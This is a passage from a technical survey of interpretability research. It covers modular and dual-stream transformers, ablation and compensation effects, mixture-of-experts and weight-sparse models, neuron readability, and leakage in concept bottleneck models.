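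A head is stable if it prefers the right word regardless of word order. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", the right word is "key", and a stable head still prefers it when the two nouns swap places. The averages of 42% and 19% come from only three pairs of sentences and don't cover all 36 heads. On one pair, for example, 6 of 12 counted heads were stable in Late Fusion and 1 of 4 in the standard model. Late Fusion had more stable heads, but these samples are too small to measure the difference precisely.

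### One head, two functions

A channel that belongs to one head can still serve several purposes. The Late Fusion study contains evidence of this, although Kerce and Fox do not discuss it.

They gave every head a position score, its average attention to the correct word when that word comes last minus its average attention when the word comes first. They called heads scoring above 0.075 "recency heads" and treated them as separate from the heads that track meaning. But the best coreference head in Late Fusion has a position score of 0.23, the second highest in the model. Three of the six heads they list as keeping their preference regardless of word order also score above 0.075.

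The two descriptions are compatible because a head can give the key more attention than the box in both orders, and much more when the key comes last. So even with isolated channels, one Late Fusion head responds both to which word fits and to where that word is. Strong attention does not require this overlap, since another Late Fusion head with the same coreference accuracy has a position score of only 0.01. In the standard model, the best coreference head also has the highest position score, at 0.19.

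### What suppressing the recency heads did

This overlap affects the main ablation experiment. The researchers turned off each model's recency heads, then measured how much more pronouns attended to the sensible word than to the distractor. They report the change as Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread across prompts. A value near zero was supposed to show that tracking position and tracking meaning are separate.

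The abstract contrasts −0.158 for Late Fusion with −0.672 for "baselines". The second figure belongs to the most isolated model, and the standard transformer's was −0.298. Even the smaller contrast is difficult to interpret:

- Late Fusion's preference for the sensible word fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%. The most isolated model's fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%. After losing its recency heads, the most isolated model still had a stronger preference than Late Fusion had at the start.
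- By the position scores, the heads above the cutoff include the best coreference head in both Late Fusion and the standard model. Silencing them would not test position alone.
- The researchers silenced seven heads in Late Fusion, three in the standard model and five in the most isolated one. Late Fusion's were all in the last three layers, where a silenced head has few later heads to disturb.

The most isolated model's results still give reason to doubt that more isolation is better. It had the worst loss and the lowest stability, with no stable heads on two of the three pairs. It also had 40% fewer parameters than the standard model, so a fair test would give it wider channels to make up the difference. Late Fusion, which had better results, let its feedforward networks mix all the channels.

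### When other parts compensate

Ablating a component can also have little effect because other components compensate for it, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, summarizes their finding that later feedforward networks can make up for a missing head. Kerce also reports that Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that become active when the main ones are disabled.

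Silencing a head can understate its importance, because a backup may compensate. If a head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct word, and a previously inactive backup adds 2.5 when the head is silenced, the score falls by only 0.5, one-sixth of the head's normal contribution. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that heads are both specialized and highly redundant, and that a plausible attention pattern does not show that a head matters to the output. The coreference percentages above measure only attention patterns.

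Kerce's remedy is to train every layer, not only the last, to predict the next token. The added losses are meant to stop layers from leaving work for later ones, and their total weight is well below that of the final prediction loss. Kerce trained two models, one with the added losses and one without. Both had frozen token streams and gates that can reduce the output of heads. Kerce then silenced a pair of heads in the last layer and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer.

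| Task | Cases | With added losses | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capitalization | 8 | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Resolving a pronoun with world knowledge | 50 | +1.15% | +0.05% |

Kerce concludes that the added losses make effects 5 to 23 times larger and expose modules that compensation had hidden. The 23 is the ratio of the two averages in the last row, and the confidence intervals for both include zero. The spread across cases is better evidence. It was ten times as large with the added losses (6.32% against 0.63%), so the first model's predictions depended more on those two heads, at least in some cases.

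The capitalization result is uncertain. A chart in the same paper gives the effects as −2.7% and −0.7%. It also shows that silencing the capitalization heads in the model without added losses changed its gender predictions by −3.3%, a larger effect than any shown for the other model. Kerce silenced heads with the same numbers in both models, but the numbering is arbitrary, so those heads may have different functions in each. That could explain the small effects without any compensation. The heads are in the last layer, so only that layer's feedforward network could have compensated for their loss.

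If Kerce's interpretation is right, it counts against relying on architecture alone. Both models had separate streams, yet the one trained normally still compensated for damage. Changing the training objective exposed the modules. But the models mixed their heads' outputs densely, so the experiment does not show whether isolated channels would have prevented compensation.

The interpretation also weakens the Late Fusion result, because the small effect counted there as evidence of separate functions could instead be evidence of hidden redundancy. To distinguish the two, the experiment would have to show that silencing the recency heads removed the model's sensitivity to position while leaving its handling of meaning intact, but the reported effects cover only meaning.

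### A better-controlled comparison

In *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, Kerce (2026) compared transformers with separate streams, per-layer losses, both, or neither, keeping the vocabulary and number of parameters the same. Kerce measured the effective number of directions in which a small change to the internal vector noticeably changes the predicted probabilities. In the middle layers of standard models, this number was only 8 out of 516. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, even without per-layer losses. Adding the losses helped less.

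Because the design varies one thing at a time, this is stronger evidence that architecture affects how well researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its internal state. It does not show that any of these vectors represents a single feature, and it concerns separate streams rather than isolated channels.

Unrelated designs are also called "two streams." *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) inserts an extra token after every word. The vectors at the original positions store information for later words, and the vectors at the new positions make predictions. This design separates the streams by position instead of by coordinate, so its results cannot show whether isolated channels are beneficial.

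The evidence for these dual-stream designs comes from Kerce and Fox's own experiments, which trained models of at most about 29 million parameters on children's stories or school materials. They acknowledge that such controlled text probably makes interpretable structure easier to learn, and that isolating the channels may hurt performance more in larger models.

### The missing test of superposition

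None of these experiments counted the features in a channel or measured how much their directions overlap. Kerce and Fox write that their architecture does not directly address superposition, though they suggest its constraints may encourage cleaner separation.

To find out, researchers could train isolated and dense models of equal size, with several random seeds for each. They could then train a sparse autoencoder on every isolated channel and on equally wide groups of dimensions in the dense models. Those groups should include subspaces learned from the data, as in Huang and Hahn's work, because a dense model's original coordinates are a weak comparison. Researchers would measure the number of features per dimension, the overlap between their directions, and how often features that share a channel are active together.

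The researchers would also need to change one feature at a time and see how the output changes, because an autoencoder can split a feature or miss it. In the best Late Fusion head, for instance, they could look for one direction that depends on word order and another that depends on which noun makes sense, then alter each separately.

If the isolated channels held as many features per dimension as the dense subspaces, isolation would have moved superposition without reducing it. A lower density would be encouraging only if the isolated model also predicted text as well as the dense model, because otherwise training may have dropped features. The fully isolated models built so far predict text less well than dense models.

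## Experts, sparse weights and activation functions

Isolating a network's channels doesn't change how strongly training favors packing extra features into each one. Other designs do change this, or make training favor some axes over others. A mixture-of-experts network runs only a few of its parts on each input. A weight-sparse network has so few connections that spreading a feature widely uses up a large share of them. Some activation functions and penalties on activity favor representations in which each unit carries one factor.

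### Running only part of the network

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's feedforward network with many separate ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts, and the layer runs only the k with the highest scores. It then adds their outputs, with higher-scoring experts contributing more to the sum. Designers use such layers mainly because they let a model have more weights without more computation per token.

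In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) rebuilt the toy model of superposition with experts. Each expert has its own weights and tries to reconstruct the whole input from a few numbers. When only one expert runs per input (k = 1), features in different experts can't interfere. In one example with 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions stored ten features, while a network of three two-dimensional experts stored eight.

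Isolated channels also prevent interference between channels, but they all run on every input. Running only one expert can lose information. If only expert A stores "fur" and only expert B stores "windows", the toy network can't restore both when they occur together. A language model loses less because the residual stream carries the token's vector past the expert layer, but the unselected expert doesn't process that vector.

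The researchers then gave each network 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. This number fell as they divided the dimensions among 4, 10 and 20 experts, and the networks with experts tended to stop at about one feature per dimension. However, the measure divides by the number of active experts (1, 2 and 5 in these networks), so the formula may account for part of the decline.

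The dense network also had the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity. The gap was about 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts grew. The higher error with experts does not fit the paper's suggestion that they could make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean only that features overlap less. An expert's neurons can still be polysemantic, as in Shi and colleagues' two-neuron example.

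They also describe a mixture of experts that needs no superposition. If at most *a* features are active together, a designer can build one expert for every possible set of *a* features, and the router can pick the expert that matches the current set. With 100 features, this takes 4,950 experts if two are active at a time and about 75 million if five are. Each expert then represents a combination of features. In the two-feature case, 99 experts store "fur", so no single module carries it.

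Two language model designs, Monet and MoE-X, also change the number or structure of the experts. Monet uses very many experts so that people can edit a model's abilities by controlling which experts are active. MoE-X uses wide ReLU experts and a router that takes sparse activity into account. Chaudhari and colleagues note that this work focuses on changing the architecture and does not settle how experts represent features.

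### Why experts specialize, when they do

Separate modules do not guarantee that a network will divide a task sensibly among them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie showed this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), using synthetic data generated by known rules. Modular networks trained in the usual way often did not learn to use a separate module for each rule, even though networks with the correct assignment built in performed better.

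Training can also settle on a poor division of inputs among experts, even judged only by the loss it is meant to reduce. In one set of toy runs with two features and three experts, a network that sent every input to the same expert had a loss of 0.08, while one that used all three had a loss of 0.025. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use of the experts, but experts can be used equally without any of them handling a recognizable kind of input.

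The starting weights of the router matter too. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks of ten experts each, with 100 features and ten dimensions per expert. After ordinary random initialization, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature without superposition. When each expert started with its own set of features, the number of such experts fell to 335. In those networks, an expert that stored a feature without superposition also received every input in which that feature was active alone.

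Experts stored only the more important features cleanly. When all features were equally important, the experts stored all of them in superposition. The architecture thus made clean features possible, but initialization and feature importance influenced which features became clean.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that an ideal division of tasks among experts exists for a simple kind of text. Each task combines sentence templates with a table of facts. For example, one task covers "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain", and another covers "English is spoken widely in Canada" and "Hindi is spoken widely in India". A one-layer transformer can separate the template from the subject and use the template to choose an expert, which then looks up the answer. The number of neurons an expert needs depends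 on its own task, not on the number of tasks.

The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it does not show that training will find them. With enough neurons, the same two experts could also divide the work by subject, with one handling Paris and English and the other Madrid and Hindi, and predict just as well. In experiments on synthetic facts, adding a training objective that guided the router with task labels, which the architecture does not provide, produced much clearer matches between tasks and experts than the standard objective did.

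Some evidence suggests that experts specialize without such labels. Nandakumar and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues on Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model whose experts specialize in relations such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital.

### Sparse weights

A dense network can store two numbers as their sum and difference without any penalty, because later weights can undo the mixing. But recovering either number then takes two weights instead of one, which matters when a network can use very few weights.

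Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such networks on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The designer sets the number of connections, but their positions are learned during training. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the units at each location to be active, so the results reflect both restrictions.

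To test readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a set accuracy when they froze every other unit at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

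One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the current position.
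3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Across the whole training distribution, only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly one meaning. A circuit can therefore be easy to follow on one task even though its parts have other uses.

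Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that both this model and dense models of similar ability failed on long nested lists. They call the signal "nesting depth", but it measures depth correctly only when the lists are about equally long.

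Each circuit took a researcher about a day to work out, and the team chose the three it studied in detail because they looked simple.

At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights also predicted code less accurately. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate between the two at each layer. They consider the results preliminary.

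### Explaining one weight at a time

Small circuits for 20 tasks leave most of a model unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model was trained on. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for recognizing those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

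A good rule identifies the positions where the weight matters and excludes the rest. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.009, which recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, or 0.8. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would recover the full effect without showing where the weight matters.

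They tested nonzero weights in the feedforward layers of four models. Drori had trained two of the models, one sparse and one dense with the same architecture, on simple stories. The table's last column counts only weights whose rules reliably passed on average across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
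| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which does not match these rates.)

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because the other two had different training data. Sparse training raised the reliable rate about sixfold. Part of this increase may be because sparse models have more weights whose removal noticeably affects the loss. About a quarter of those weights passed. The dense models have hardly any such weights, so a rule has less of an effect to describe.

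Even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights failed the strict test. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. Sparse weights therefore make readable parts more common, but most individual connections still lack a short description.

### Making some axes cheaper

Sparse weights discourage a network from mixing features across coordinates, and an activation function can do the same. Elhage and colleagues tried the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each number in a layer by its softmax weight. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) but (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks much more than one that occupies a single neuron. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, without a loss in performance. However, some of the remaining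 features may have become harder to find, which would be another case of superposition being moved instead of removed.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found an exact condition for a simpler network. It receives a list of factors, s, and encodes them in units that can't be negative:

z = W_in s + b_in ≥ 0

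s = W_out z + b_out

There are more units than factors, and the factors must be perfectly recoverable. Among the codes that meet these requirements, the network uses the one with the lowest energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a penalty on large weights. Brains need energy to fire neurons, and the common machine-learning counterparts are ReLU units and weight decay.

Suppose the factors are the heights of two balls, measured from the middle of the image. One code gives each ball its own unit, with values s₁ + b and s₂ + b. Another uses the 45-degree rotation, with values (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b. The weights are equally large in both codes, so only the activity differs. The constant b must be just large enough to keep the units from going negative.

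| Heights that occur, equally often | b, separate | Energy, separate | b, mixed | Energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ball at 1 or −1, in all four combinations | 1 | 4 | 1.41 | 6 |
| One ball at 1 or −1 while the other is at 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.71 | 2 |

In the first row, the balls are sometimes at the bottom together, so the mixed code's first unit needs a large constant. That constant adds to the unit's activity on every input, so separate units require less activity overall. In the second row, the balls are never at the bottom together, so the constant can be smaller and the mixed code requires less activity than separate units.

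More generally, Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best code gives each unit at most one factor if every combination of the factors' extreme values occurs in the data. The factors don't have to be independent. Even if the balls were at the same height in 98% of examples, the best code would still use separate units for them, as long as each ball was sometimes at its highest when the other was at its lowest.

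There is also an exact test. For two factors with averages of zero, whose minimum values are no farther from zero than their maximum values, write

F = [ (min s₁)², −⟨s₁s₂⟩ ; −⟨s₁s₂⟩, (min s₂)² ],

where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product and the semicolon separates the rows. The units separate exactly when the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 fits inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data. In both rows of the table, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square of heights in the first row contains this circle, but the diamond in the second row does not. In one of the researchers' simulations, removing a single data point was enough to change the best code from separate to mixed.

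The proof covers a linear network that receives the factors directly, but experiments with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one experiment, the input was a grid with a single lit pixel, and the network was trained to output which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When these two answers were independent, the hidden units separated them in a network with ReLU units and energy penalties, but not in one without these constraints. Removing combinations of extreme values caused much more mixing than adding an equal amount of dependence in other ways. A network trained on realistic images of objects showed the same effect.

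This result addresses how the axes within a channel line up with the factors, which isolating the channels does not determine. But it assumes more units than factors, so superposition is unnecessary. It also depends on which combinations of factors occur in the data, which a designer can rarely control.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

A network may keep two functions separate even when every neuron contributes to both. Suppose function A depends on a number a, function B depends on a number b, and two neurons store a + b and a − b. Removing either neuron damages both functions. But removing the direction (1, 1) from the neurons' activations erases a and leaves b intact, and removing (1, −1) does the reverse.

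Neuroscientists call it a double dissociation when one kind of damage impairs only one function and another kind impairs only a second. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for this pattern at several levels in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. At the unit level, the two functions have to occupy different neurons. At the orthogonal level, they may occupy different subspaces that a rotation reveals. At the linear level, any invertible linear map may be used to reveal them, as long as it does not stretch the space too much.

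They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The networks used either softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive) or tanh units (whose output ranges from −1 to 1). The table gives the double-dissociation index for those two tasks.

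| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After an invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network separates these tasks to some extent, but along directions that don't match its neurons, so a researcher who looked only at individual neurons would conclude that it had no modules for them. The softplus result fits the theory of nonnegative units, though the experiment did not isolate nonnegativity from the other differences between softplus and tanh.

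This result is of limited help to a designer who wants named modules. The researchers found the subspaces by training a linear map on data labeled by task, so someone has to know the two functions in advance. They also chose two tasks that share no computation, which makes separation easier.

They report similar separations between content and style in vision models and between syntax and meaning in language models. For those models, they mainly tested whether an image or sentence and its nearest neighbors within a subspace shared the right property. This shows that the information is separable, but selective damage would be stronger evidence that the computations are separate.

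### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

Researchers designed many special architectures because they believed ordinary neurons were too mixed to interpret. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this belief in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons.

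Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image network in which researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

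So architecture can greatly affect readability even when no one designed it for that purpose. The improvements did not divide the network into isolated channels or assign concepts to its parts.

For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron that responds to one feature when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles even though both features share one dimension, as in the toy model's arrangement W = (1, −1).

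The figure also depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as orderly growth rather than arbitrary mixing, but someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might still count two features. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

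At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", though it seems polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

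A neuron can be interpretable without being a complete module. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feedforward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and a judge model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some genuinely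 polysemantic neurons.

These results weaken the claim that a network needs a special architecture to have readable parts. Designers of modular networks now have to show that their networks are more readable than a well-trained ordinary network examined with current tools.

### Objections to the neuron findings

The results for silencing weak neurons come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron might still have a clear meaning, but explaining a single prediction would mean considering twenty times as many.

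Routing may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly numbers to one expert, even an unselective neuron in that expert will seem to detect numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not test the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

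Accuracy also depends on the test inputs. A passage about Colorado is easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about Utah, so 95% accuracy may overstate how precise the descriptions are. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text could still miss a rare but important use.

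Some studies find that neurons are worse units of analysis than the alternatives. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of AlexNet, an early image network, than neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's explanation that outdated architectures produce messy neurons could apply to it too. More recently, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

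The findings also concern only feedforward neurons, while the channels in Kerce and Fox's transformers divide the residual stream. The residual stream has no nonlinearity like the one that gives the neurons' own axes a special role. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream, but not the neurons, to compress extra features into nearly perpendicular directions, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, a model can have readable neurons while its residual stream holds features in superposition, and the neuron findings don't show whether isolating residual channels would reduce that superposition.

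## From a recovered factor to a human concept

Even if a network meets every condition of a recovery theorem and one of its modules holds exactly one true factor, a person will find that module meaningful only if the factor is also a concept they use. None of the recovery theorems proves that it is.

Some definitions include this premise. Wang and colleagues describe disentanglement as separating the factors behind the data into "variables with semantic meaning". *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that discrete variables generate text and defines their values as human-interpretable attributes, such as tenses or topics. It then relates a language model's representation to these variables, much as Liu and colleagues did. That relationship does not depend on whether anyone can interpret the variables.

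### Two complete descriptions of a color

A screen makes orange from red, green and blue light, but people who choose colors often prefer to think in hue, saturation and brightness.

| | Red, green, blue | Hue, saturation, brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | (1, 0.5, 0) | (30°, 1, 1) |
| The same orange at half the brightness | (0.5, 0.25, 0) | (30°, 1, 0.5) |
| The first orange with blue light added | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0°, 0.5, 1) |

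Dimming the color changes two numbers in the left-hand column and one in the right, while adding blue light changes one in the left and two in the right. Neither description is more complete, because anyone can convert one into the other, although grays have no definite hue.

Requiring the factors to be independent doesn't settle the choice either. If a program picks the amounts of red, green and blue independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then hue, saturation and brightness are also independent of one another. (Brightness is the largest of the three amounts. Given its value, the other two are uniform between 0 and that value, so their ratios to it, which determine hue and saturation, don't depend on brightness. A similar argument shows that hue and saturation are independent of each other.) A preference for few connections does settle it, in favor of red, green and blue, because each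 of a camera's three readings depends on only one of those amounts but on all three of hue, saturation and brightness. This is so even if everyone who will use the network thinks in hues.

Positions raise the same problem. Manhattan's street grid is turned about 29 degrees from north, so walking 100 meters uptown takes a person 87 meters north and 48 meters east. Every corner can be located by its distance uptown and crosstown or by its distance north and east, and a resident may find the first description natural while a sailor finds the second natural.

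Wang and colleagues credit Higgins and colleagues with a more formal definition of disentanglement. It splits the group of possible changes to the world into parts and requires each part of the representation to respond to one part of the group. But movements on a map can be split into uptown and crosstown just as well as into north and east, so someone has to choose the split before the definition applies.

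### Alignment with a particular person

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, therefore treat agreement with a person's concepts as a separate requirement, which they call *alignment*. They distinguish the factors that generated the data, the network's representation and the person's own concepts. These can differ widely. The processes that ripen an apple cause its appearance, but most people know nothing about them and just see that it is red. A color-blind person can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced an image.

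Their test imagines a person with one knob for each concept, who turns a knob and watches the network's variables. The person can transfer the concept's name to a variable if two conditions hold:

- The variable responds to that concept and to no other.
- As the concept's value rises, the variable always rises or always falls, on average.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. If a variable stored the heights 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 7, 2, 9 and 4, no information would be lost, but a person could not predict how the variable would change when the ball was raised. For a single continuous factor on an unbroken range, any continuous invertible remapping satisfies the second condition. Theorems about whole blocks don't guarantee this, because a block can hold any invertible remapping of several coordinates.

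For blocks, Marconato and colleagues require instead that the person can follow the remapping. A person might follow rotated axes or polar coordinates but not a complicated warping of the plane, even an invertible one. They consider this a psychological matter that researchers can assess with user studies. They also accept alignment that is approximate or that covers only the concepts in use. For example, a network that explains whether apples are ripe needs a reliable "red" but may never need "blue".

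A competing definition is based on a person's reasoning instead of individual variables. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same result. Suppose a network decides whether a pictured digit, 0 or 1, is even. On one route, the network computes its answer and the user translates it into words. On the other, the user translates the network's inputs into words, such as "not a one, not red", and then works out the answer unaided.

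Under this definition, any function is interpretable given the right translation and user, and some are interpretable only for part of their inputs. Checking every input is infeasible even for 100 black-or-white pixels, which have about 10³⁰ combinations. Barbiero and colleagues prove that a shorter check requires a smaller set of variables that keeps everything relevant to the answer, along with a *sound* translation, in which the new word applies to the same objects as the old one. For example, "red" can be translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum", which means "one".

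The definitions differ on whether uptown and crosstown coordinates are interpretable to a sailor. The coordinates fail the two-condition test, because moving north changes both of them, but they can pass Barbiero and colleagues' test if the sailor knows the conversion. Both definitions make interpretability relative to a person, whose concepts are not part of the network's architecture, so something else has to supply them.

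### Labels and leakage

The most direct way to link a recovered factor to a human concept is to add labels. Concept bottleneck models use them to tie each unit of a middle layer to a word people already use. A labeled unit can still carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*.

Marconato and colleagues discuss a case from Havasi and colleagues in which a network must tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". Nearly all the animals have both, so with equal numbers of each species, a network that knew both concepts perfectly would still classify only about 50% of the animals correctly. But the concept layer outputs probabilities, and training could set "has fur" to 0.97 for dogs and 0.93 for cats. Both values count as "yes", so the network still predicts the concept with perfect accuracy, and the next layer can identify the species by checking whether the value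 exceeds 0.95.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. If the cat-and-dog network were right 90% of the time, its leakage would be 40 percentage points. With leakage, correcting a concept by hand can make the answer worse. Someone who confirms that a cat has fur sets the value to exactly 1, which the next layer interprets as meaning "dog".

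*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two other measures, both of which are zero if nothing leaks. One is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. The other applies to pairs of concepts. It is the information that one prediction gives about the other, beyond what the true values of the two concepts have in common.

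| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Each row comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little. The energy-based design in the last row appears successful, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it among the remedies for leakage. But *Measuring What Matters* attributes its score to the design predicting the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts are clean partly because the answer doesn't depend on them.

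A different test scrambles the concepts' meanings. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied it to a "label-free" bottleneck, which replaces human annotations with scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a phrase. If the network relied on the concepts' meanings, shuffling the scores should have reduced its accuracy to chance, or 10% on a dataset with ten classes. Instead, the bottleneck leaked strongly, because its last layer drew class information from the continuous concept values.

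Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the decimals that encoded the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks as an improvised limit on information. In the cat-and-dog example, rounding would also return accuracy to 50%, because leakage was compensating for an inadequate list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs can perform much worse when forced to rely on the bottleneck alone.

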